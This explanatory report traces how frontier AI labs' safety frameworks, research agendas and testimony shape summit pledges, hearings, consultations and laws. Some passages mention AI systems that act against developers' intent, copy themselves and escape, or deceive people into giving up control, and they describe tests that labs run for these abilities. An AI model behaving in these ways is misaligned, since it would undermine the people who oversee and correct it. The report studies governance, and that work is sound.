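# How AI labs' safety documents reach governments and shape the language of regulation

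## What labs publish about safety and who in government reads it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish safety documents that describe what could go wrong with more powerful systems, what research might prevent it and what the labs commit to doing. No law required these documents when the labs began publishing them. Government officials now read them regularly. Officials also invite the labs to summits, question their executives in hearings and collect their comments on draft rules, and regulators in California and the European Union now expect the companies to explain in writing how they manage severe risks. Labs and legislators share some vocabulary. Labs use "frontier model", meaning a model at or beyond the current limit of capability, to describe their own products, and legislators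 use it to specify whom a law applies to.

Labs and governments may share a vocabulary because the companies taught governments how to think about the problem, or because both were looking at the same problem and drawing on the same few experts. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about particular terms and laws, and it helps to know first what sort of documents the labs produce.

### Three kinds of document

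A *research agenda* is a document in which a lab explains which safety problems it works on and why. Google DeepMind's agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company means to avoid harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole. The plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs a wide range of non-physical tasks at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that someone will build such a system by 2030.

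Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sorts the dangers into four areas. Misuse is when a person directs the system to do harm. Misalignment is when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes are when it causes harm without knowing. Structural risks arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The technical programme covers only misuse and misalignment. The paper leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering and sets structural risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

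Most of the paper, which Nolan (2025) put at 145 pages, is for other researchers, but the authors also hope to build agreement on standards so that competition does not push every company towards less safety. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) announced the paper in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, where they wrote of a continuing dialogue with "policy stakeholders globally". Journalists noticed the political side at once. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) set the paper against a Trump administration and an industry intent on beating China to AGI.

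In an *approach document*, a lab explains to a general or official audience how it handles safety as a whole. One example is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which names no individual authors and is written as "we". Anthropic argues that AI may have a very large impact within a decade and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Because nobody can tell in advance how hard this problem will be, the company proposes a range of experimental research to suit different levels of difficulty. If the problem is easy, existing techniques are nearly enough. If it cannot be solved, Anthropic sees its job as gathering the evidence and warning the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous systems.

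Anthropic published the piece because more people had become aware of AI progress. In it, Anthropic calls on companies, policymakers and civil society to put serious effort into planning, and concedes that its work on AI may have biased its view. It also says it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met.

Such commitments make up a *safety framework*, a lab's written policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each, it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI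 checks whether a model has reached them by running dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that could cause severe harm. Safeguards must be ready before release if a model reaches the "High" threshold, and during development if it reaches "Critical".

The framework has no named authors either. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do about each model. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. So the framework is mainly a set of internal company rules that outsiders may read. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, nonetheless files the first version, which OpenAI (2023) issued on 18 December 2023, as it does legislation. The entry gives the same day for proposal and enactment and describes the text as "enacted by a private-sector company".

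Labs can easily change their own safety rules. The 2023 version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, as a fourth danger. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for its skill at cyberattack. The *Financial Times* reported the break-up of the team behind the framework, but OpenAI denies it (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

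### Which kind officials ask for

Officials ask for frameworks, and the clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which the company published in May 2026 to show how its practices meet legal requirements. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the "Frontier AI Framework" that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to the EU AI Act. OpenAI cites no obligation under the California law or the EU code to publish a research agenda or an essay on the company's outlook.

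The preference makes sense because a framework sets rules for what the company will do if a model has a certain capability, and an official can ask whether the company followed them. A research agenda describes what a lab hopes to find out, so the lab hasn't broken a promise if it fails to do so.

The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law draws on both the statute and the company's own Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance framework instead uses the statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Because of the law, it also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own list, though the company calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no graded levels for it. OpenAI took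 the description of the most dangerous level of hacking ability almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework.

DeepMind's four areas influenced this text less. Shah and colleagues deliberately defined them by who, if anyone, intends the harm, rather than by subject. The legal document sorts risks by subject: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. If research agendas influence regulation, they probably do so indirectly, by supplying ideas that other people put into frameworks and bills.

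### Four official settings and their legal force

A company's text can reach government in several settings, and its legal effect depends almost entirely on which.

A summit declaration is a statement that governments agree on at an international meeting. Unless they frame it as a treaty, it is a political promise. Courts do not enforce it and it places no obligations on companies, but other governments and the press can criticize a signatory that ignores it. Company pledges at these meetings are also voluntary.

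In a legislative hearing, a committee questions witnesses in public. Testimony goes on the record, and a witness who knowingly lies to the US Congress commits a crime. But testimony doesn't change anyone's legal duties. A hearing matters because of what legislators learn from it and the words they have in mind when they start drafting.

A public consultation is an invitation to comment on a question or a proposed rule. Its weight varies by country. For most US federal regulations, it is a legal step known as notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal, gives the public time to respond, answers the comments and issues a final version, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, puts the time from notice to final rule at several months to several years.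 A company's comment is not binding, but its wording may appear in the binding regulation that follows.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone within its scope, courts enforce it, and only the legislature can amend it. According to LawAI, a statute takes far more time and political effort than an agency regulation, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is more likely to survive a court challenge. Agencies can write more detailed rules and update them more easily. Lawmakers often combine the two by putting a broad definition in the statute and having an agency keep a precise one up to date.

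### Why officials lean on company text

LawAI notes that congressional offices have many responsibilities and limited resources, so they seldom build deep knowledge of a narrow field. Agencies do better, but frontier AI is hard even for them because the labs have the unreleased models and run many of the tests. Nobody can measure most of a model's abilities until its developer has trained it, and the science of testing for danger is young. An official who must define a dangerous capability on a short deadline can write a definition from scratch or start from a lab's attempt in its safety framework.

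Think tanks act as intermediaries between labs and governments, sometimes with companies taking part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the conclusions of a roundtable involving Google DeepMind expressly to help policymakers prepare for more capable systems.

Information capture is the influence that firms gain when regulators depend on them for technical information. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, nine of whom named the management of information as a channel of industry influence. The interviews record what informed people suspect, without measuring how often it happens. The researchers also call industry participation an important part of policymaking, and they propose more technical expertise in government and civil society as a remedy. It is harder to tell whether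 the labs' influence amounts to regulatory capture, which shifts regulation from the public interest towards the industry's, or whether a safety framework is a costly signal, one that a company would find too burdensome to send if it did not mean it.

Lawmakers also have reason to borrow the labs' terms. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a LawAI review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, points out that several labs openly say they are trying to build AGI. If lawmakers use the same word, the public can debate that goal and hold the companies to account for it, even if the goal proves out of reach. But such terms carry associations, and people who use "AGI" in the same meeting may mean different things by it.

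### Why a definition matters in law

A loose term matters more in a statute than in a research paper, because a statute's definitions determine who must obey it. A common test for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, provisionally set its reporting threshold for general-purpose models at 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. When LawAI's paper on frontier models was written, the most capable models had taken about 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer. A model of that size exceeded the European threshold, but no model then in existence reached the American one.

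Courts ultimately decide what an unclear legal term means. In many jurisdictions judges give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so they may read "frontier AI" differently from a lab's safety team. LawAI gives the example of a US statute that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won in 2011 because courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In a similar case today, judges would choose the reading they found more faithful to the statute, unless they found that Congress had left the definition to the agency.

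A definition can also be clear but cover the wrong thing. The LawAI review calls this governance misspecification, where the law regulates a proxy that fails to match the danger. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically placing them in orbit. A compute threshold runs the same risk, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation.

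Definitions also determine what a company has to do and when it has done enough. A lab that must guard against incidents that kill 50 people has to look for more risks than one that must guard only against incidents that kill thousands. When the law asks a company to write a framework, the company's own text sets much of the standard. OpenAI states in its legal framework that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds further protections. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by what it calls a holistic judgment of the evidence, and it describes the thresholds largely in words from its own earlier policy. California's legislators and the drafters of the EU Code chose to ask for such a document, but OpenAI chose most of what went into it.

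## How company documents reach governments through summits and hearings

In September 2023, two years before California passed its transparency law, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. No law required them to answer. Britain was about to host the first international summit on frontier AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the government wanted the replies to inform the talks.

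### The Bletchley letter

On 4 September the government had opened formal discussions with other countries and several frontier AI companies. It also published five objectives for the summit. One of them, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. In her letter, Donelan asked the companies what they were already doing.

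Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company sent in a letter dated 5 October. OpenAI's reply (2023) is dated 26 October. The companies' replies came out together on 27 October. The same day, the UK Government published its own account of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which covers the same nine areas as its request to the companies.

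| Area | What it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Managing risk as models grow more capable, with risk thresholds and safeguards chosen in advance | A newer method that some companies already used |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangerous abilities and harms, including by simulated attack | July 2023 commitments |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, users and other developers about models and incidents | July 2023 commitments |
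| Security controls, including securing model weights | Preventing theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | July 2023 commitments |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws | July 2023 commitments |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other signs that AI made or altered something | July 2023 commitments |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Doing safety research, sharing it and working with outside researchers | July 2023 commitments |
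| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watching for harmful use after release and preparing for the worst cases | Added by the UK |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for material that could make a model more dangerous | Added by the UK |

Leading companies had made the July 2023 commitments voluntarily to the White House. Under six of the nine headings, Britain was asking companies how they were keeping those commitments. British officials added misuse and training data because they thought risk management would need more than the July list.

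Official counts of the companies that replied differ. The UK Government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A Press Association report, LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), lists the same six. The UK Government's web page linking to the replies also lists Inflection, which was building a personal AI assistant, making seven. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the replies as the summit opened and called Inflection a late addition. The press notice was therefore probably right on the day, and officials probably updated the page afterwards.

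The number of areas varies too. Anthropic refers to nine, but Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) opens by saying that the minister had asked about seven. This may be a slip, since the reply covers all nine. It does so under eight headings, treating vulnerability reports and misuse monitoring together, and then adds a heading of its own, "AI for Good". Seven would also fit a draft of the letter without the two British additions, although Google DeepMind answers on both of them and mentions the government's questions about misuse.

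A third discrepancy matters more because it concerns who influenced whom. On 9 November 2023, ministers told Parliament that seven companies had published their policies in response to the government's overview of safety processes (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*). But Anthropic had answered, under headings the government had chosen, three weeks before the overview came out. The overview contained the government's view of what a good answer might include.

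### A menu drawn partly from company practice

The government was open about the sources of *Emerging processes*. Frontier companies already followed some of the practices in the document, and academics and civil society groups were considering others. Officials wrote that they had worked with companies, research institutes and civil society throughout. They credited the ideas to these groups collectively, which makes it hard to trace a particular practice to one company.

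The paper said it was not government policy. It described itself as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations and left each company to judge which items applied to it. It was also intended to help companies write their safety policies, so ideas were meant to pass from government to companies as well as from companies to government.

Some of the items are demanding. Under responsible capability scaling, a company would define its risk thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It would set lower "buffer" thresholds to avoid overshooting the serious ones, and prepare to pause development or release if the promised safeguards were not ready. It would inform the relevant government authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before release. The officials conceded that the science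 of testing was too young for predefined tests to catch every risk, so they allowed companies to consider wider evidence as well. OpenAI now decides by "holistic judgment", which relies heavily on that allowance.

### What Google DeepMind reported and what it asked for

In its long reply, Google DeepMind separated what it had already done from what it was still "building or exploring". It explained that the second group mostly concerned future models. It used "frontier" to mean the coming generation of models, so much of what it wrote about frontier safety described plans.

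Google's established practices were mostly those of a large, careful technology company. A central team reviewed new projects against the company's 2018 AI Principles. Another team worked with researchers to assess the ethics and safety of any model that might pose risks, and updated the assessment during development. A council of senior leaders, which had met regularly for more than five years, then recommended whether to proceed and on what conditions. Google also used teams to attack its models and find weaknesses, rewarded people who reported flaws, and had a new watermark for AI-generated images. It tested language models already in use for content safety, fairness and inclusion.

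Google DeepMind was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help).

The company was also exploring a system that would place each model in a risk category and recommend safeguards for each category, though it was still deciding what the categories would be. Before training, staff would assign a category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of similar models, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not much more capable than expected. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, and a team that wanted looser ones would have to persuade an expert committee. For the riskier categories, the company was considering strict information security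 and a way to track a model's deployments and roll them back.

OpenAI's reply gave the government more findings about its models than Google DeepMind's, which mostly explained how the company made decisions. OpenAI described how specialists compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4 sometimes cut the research time by several hours without loss of accuracy, though OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had also tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could replicate themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it.

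Google DeepMind's requests were modest and mostly about coordination. It wanted governments to build international support for the July commitments, bring more developers into them, help start an industry of outside testers and certifiers, and keep national rules compatible. It thought policies should stay flexible because the risks were poorly understood, and should not stifle innovation unnecessarily. It also wanted frontier developers to follow a shared process for managing risk.

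Two of Google DeepMind's remarks bear on who ends up defining safety. The company wrote that leading labs should help policymakers develop expertise in evaluation, which would meet a real need but carry some risk of information capture. It also wrote that deciding how well a model must do on a test to be considered safe enough for release is "a normative decision that needs to be taken in a legitimate way". Yet in the system it was exploring, its own staff and a committee would make that decision. The government's paper likewise left thresholds to companies, in consultation with outsiders, and neither document proposed that the state should set them.

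### The missing outside assessment

Soares thought most of the nine requests were reasonable, but that the list had a glaring gap because nobody independent would assess the risk. Governments would have to take each company's word that it was being careful enough. He suggested a panel of actuaries, independent of the labs, who would estimate the danger from each lab's work separately from its benefits. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a lab should be allowed to continue. He also wanted governments to plan for a case the letter left out, in which a leading lab finds a danger it cannot fix while smaller groups are close behind.

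The criticism is only partly fair to the government, because *Emerging processes* does recommend outside evaluators, external verification and independent audits. But none of the nine headings is about outside assessment, and the government's scheme has outsiders verify the company's judgment, whereas Soares wanted outsiders to make the judgment.

He considered none of the replies adequate, ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest and Meta's lowest. Matthew Gray, who reviewed them with him, doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents unless a company disputed a question or answered it foolishly. One company might offer a larger reward than another for reporting flaws, for example, but it is hard to say whether that matters. Gray also noticed that Google DeepMind changed the subject in its answer about monitoring after release. The company described how it tracked researchers'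 use of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and reported the benefits as over a million users and possibly trillions of dollars saved.

More recent pledges give outside checks a stronger role. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, centred on independent audits and internal controls. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), each company first reviews its own risks, then brings in outside auditors and evaluators, and its board reviews the auditors' reports. This partly meets Soares's request, but his panel would have reported to governments with the power to stop a lab, whereas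 this process ends with the company's own board.

### Publishing in time for a summit

A summit gives companies a deadline for having something to show. OpenAI used the Bletchley summit to announce its Preparedness team, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry. The team would track four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous replication. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned its "contributions to the Summit" and promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which would set out tests, protective actions and lines of responsibility. OpenAI published the policy as the Preparedness Framework in December, about six weeks after the summit.

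Soares quoted OpenAI's reply to the British government with the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy". A later copy in the AGORA archive has "Preparedness Framework" in the same sentence and still carries the October date, so OpenAI evidently updated the text to use the new name. The edit looks harmless, but it means that a company's current web page may differ from what officials read at the time. In both versions, OpenAI explains that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms, without any increase in scale.

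Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), Tom Lue, who leads governance at the company, presented the framework as a contribution to the discussions there. He described it as a set of procedures for anticipating capabilities that could cause severe harm, and for detecting and reducing the danger. When the company replied to Donelan seven months earlier, it was only exploring such a scheme.

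Lue also asked governments to make the international scientific report on AI safety permanent, loosely following the model of the UN's climate panel. Britain had commissioned the report at Bletchley. He asked the countries at Seoul to agree on a plan for standardising tests, and warned against national testing rules that duplicate or contradict each other. A single standard would save a global company a lot of work. The labs would probably also have much influence over it, since the industry's Frontier Model Forum was already discussing best practice with the British and American testing institutes.

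At Seoul, companies pledged to produce safety frameworks, and they published another round of documents before the Paris summit in February 2025. Google DeepMind updated its framework on 4 February, the week before the summit. According to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), the new version covered model security and the risk that models might deceive people into giving up control. Lue told Semafor that the methods had to change because developers were now getting more capability out of models during use as well as training.

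OpenAI's progress report for the same summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, sets out the rules of the company's Preparedness Framework at the time. OpenAI scored each model's risk after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower. A committee of the board could delay a major release. The report also lists outside checks, including tests of o1-preview and o1 by the American and British government institutes.

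OpenAI said in its progress report for the Paris summit that it was already revising these rules. Persuasion was still on its list of tracked dangers at the time, but OpenAI removed it later that year. Officials who rely on a progress report made for a summit have to keep checking whether it is still true.

OpenAI and Lue both explicitly tied their publications to the summits. For Google DeepMind's February update, the evidence that the summits prompted it is mainly its timing. The summits seem to have affected when companies published more than what they wrote. OpenAI, for example, did not have its actual frameworks out in time for Bletchley or Paris, and offered an announcement and a progress report instead.

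Companies were asked for something different at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Their main joint offering was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced on 19 February. Fortune (2026) describes two voluntary undertakings, one to share data on real-world AI use and the other to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* explains that the data is meant to support policy on matters such as jobs. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

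The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the New Delhi outcome a retreat. Its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the Seoul pledge had asked companies to define what level of risk was intolerable and to hold back models that exceeded it. The New Delhi commitments focus on usage data and languages, and the governments' declaration doesn't mention frontier AI. The paper adds that the Seoul pledge had limited effect, since several signatories had still not published a framework. Brookings (2026) saw the whole agenda moving from safety towards adoption and development.

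Google published a safety document that month, its *Progress Report* (2026), which describes an updated Frontier Safety Framework with a new threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change what users believe or do on a scale that could cause severe harm. But Google had issued such reports in earlier years, so the date is weak evidence of a link to the New Delhi summit. When the hosts stopped asking about severe risks, the companies' joint pledge stopped addressing them, even though Google at least was still working on them. That counts against the idea that labs simply dictate what summits discuss.

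Companies also sign text that others have drafted. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, wrote them. The negotiations took two months, which gave the companies time to influence the wording.

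### Testimony to the US Senate

Executives who testify sometimes go well beyond anything their company has published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so on 16 May 2023. He appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) led with Altman's proposal for a new agency, American or global, to license the most powerful systems. Altman described the rest of his plan in an exchange with Senator John Kennedy at the hearing. He wanted safety standards based on dangerous capability evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could replicate itself and escape. He also wanted independent experts to audit whether models met the standards. He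 said OpenAI could supply a longer list of things to test for, and he agreed to send it when Kennedy asked.

A senator asked what the rules should be and a company offered to write down the contents, which is about as direct as the route from a lab to a legislator gets. The example also came from OpenAI's own experience, since the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication before its release. At the time, OpenAI had no published framework and nothing that said which test results would stop it from releasing a model. Altman was recommending a legal requirement that his company had not yet adopted in writing. OpenAI put the written version, Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), on its own website alongside its other statements about safety.

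Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Two academics, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, appeared with him, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* of the hearing (2023). Amodei warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to produce biological weapons. He recommended that the United States secure its AI supply chain, require tests of the most powerful models, and help fund the testing, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

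Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published that March, was mainly an argument about uncertainty and research. Amodei, by contrast, warned senators of a specific danger and listed actions the government should take. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September, so he too called for mandatory testing before his company had published its own rules on when a model would need stronger safeguards.

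OpenAI's next contribution was much closer to a company document. On 6 December 2023 Mądry gave a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held outside the normal committee system. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) said the company was "currently developing" its Preparedness Framework, which it published 12 days later.

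The statement already described most of the structure. OpenAI would measure and forecast its models' risks in four areas, look for dangers it had not yet thought of and set thresholds that triggered changes in security, development and release. The Preparedness team would do the technical work and report on it regularly, and a group drawn from across the company would advise on decisions. Mądry mentioned thresholds but did not tell the senators that a model would need a "medium" score for release, or that a score above "high" would halt its development. A legislator would need those details to judge how strict the policy was or to copy it into a bill.

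Mądry's statement also proposes no legislation. In May, Altman had asked for licences and compulsory tests, and by December OpenAI was explaining to senators how it would govern itself. The two men had different jobs and spoke at different kinds of meeting, so the contrast may not reflect a change of policy.

In 2023 Altman asked Congress for binding tests, at a time when he had no framework to point to. By his next appearance there, on 8 May 2025, OpenAI had published the detailed second version of its Preparedness Framework, and his position had changed. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down". Fortune (2025) found the senators largely friendly and the hearing focused on beating China.

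OpenAI may now have been offering its framework as a reason not to regulate, or Altman may have been adapting to a Congress and an administration that cared more about China than about safety. He could also oppose bad rules and still want good ones, and he did not permanently abandon public oversight. IAPS reports that in New Delhi in February 2026 he suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear programmes, an idea OpenAI had first raised in mid-2023. The American delegation at the same summit rejected any global governance of AI.

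## How companies supply evidence and bill text through consultations and lobbying

Sam Altman offered Senator Kennedy a list of tests at a public hearing. Companies also submit written answers to government consultations and privately give proposals to legislators' staff.

A US agency can gather ideas before it drafts anything by publishing a request for information, often called a request for comment. The notice lists questions and a deadline, and anyone may reply in a public file called a docket. If the agency later proposes a binding rule, it must still go through notice and comment. The agency can ignore the early replies, but officials may not yet have decided what the problem is or what to call it, so a reply at this stage can suggest terms as well as answers.

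### The AI Action Plan consultation

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put into a national AI Action Plan. President Trump had ordered the plan in January to sustain American dominance in AI. More than 10,000 people and organisations replied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all had safety frameworks by then.

OpenAI used little of its safety material in its submission of 13 March, which is mostly about competition with China. OpenAI wanted the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, as well as more data centres and power. It also proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testing and that the government, in return, shield them from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

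Google's submission was also mostly about matters outside its safety framework. The company asked for copyright exceptions for training, export controls that burden American cloud companies less, and a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

Anthropic's submission, sent on 6 March, had the most in common with its safety framework. The company expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. It wanted the government to test American and foreign models for national security risks, and it wanted better security at the labs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with both. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, which are outside the scope of a scaling policy.

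The final plan, published in July 2025, directed the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. It also backed faster permits for data centres and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, a milder approach to state law than OpenAI and Google had wanted. It did not address copyright or require labs to publish a safety framework.

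Anthropic said that the plan reflected many of its recommendations. But days earlier, against Anthropic's advice on exports, the administration had announced that Nvidia could resume selling H20 chips to China. The testing centre already existed, and the administration wanted more data centres regardless of what the labs said. The overlap between the submissions and the plan is therefore weak evidence that the submissions changed it.

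### Who supplies evidence in comments

A larger set of comments can at least show who gives regulators evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets on AI. It considers a form of information capture in which firms gain control through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish their notices, for AI terms. The search returned 208 results, and they kept the dockets that focused on AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets, opened by ten agencies, had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-copies from mass campaigns and files with no usable text.

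A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each sentence containing a citation, together with the source. The team wrote separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and compared the results with 101 comments that its members had marked up by hand. The model's F1 score on citations was between 0.81 and 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses citations or reports ones that are not there. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. They used fixed rules first, then Claude Opus 5 with web search, and coded the uncertain cases by hand.

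Long comments contain more citations, so the team used a regression that holds length constant. It also allows for the habits of particular organisations and the topics of particular dockets. For a typical organisation and docket, the fitted model amounts to this:

expected citations = 4.01 × r × (L / L₀)^1.26

Here L is the comment's word count, L₀ is a typical word count, and r depends on who is commenting and equals 1 for businesses. A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations.

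| Commenter | All citations, relative to business (r) | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles cited, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 | 8.16 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 | 3.39 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 | 5.57 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 | 1.13 (no clear difference) |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

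Businesses mostly cited websites, citing research articles 83 per cent less often and legal sources 94 per cent less often. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms submit informal comments and their associations argue in the legal terms agencies use.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 per cent cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. If repeated self-citation is a way of capturing regulators, some of industry's critics do it too, since the 38 comprised 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

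Businesses stood out for how often they cited preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, when citing their own research. Preprints made up 64.1 per cent of these citations, compared with 48.6 per cent for civil society and 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and the team presents it as a pattern for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and made up 41.9 per cent of all the research citations. By the study's own count, universities referred to their own research in 40.3 per cent of the works they cited and businesses in 15.6 per cent, so the discussion in *Honest Brokers* goes too far in saying that businesses do this most often.

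Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the view that public comments alone are a means to information capture. That seems right if capture means overwhelming an agency with studies. But a lab can also have influence because only its staff have seen its test results. A comment that asserts those results may contain no citations, and the study would count it as poor in evidence. Tran and colleagues write that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority.

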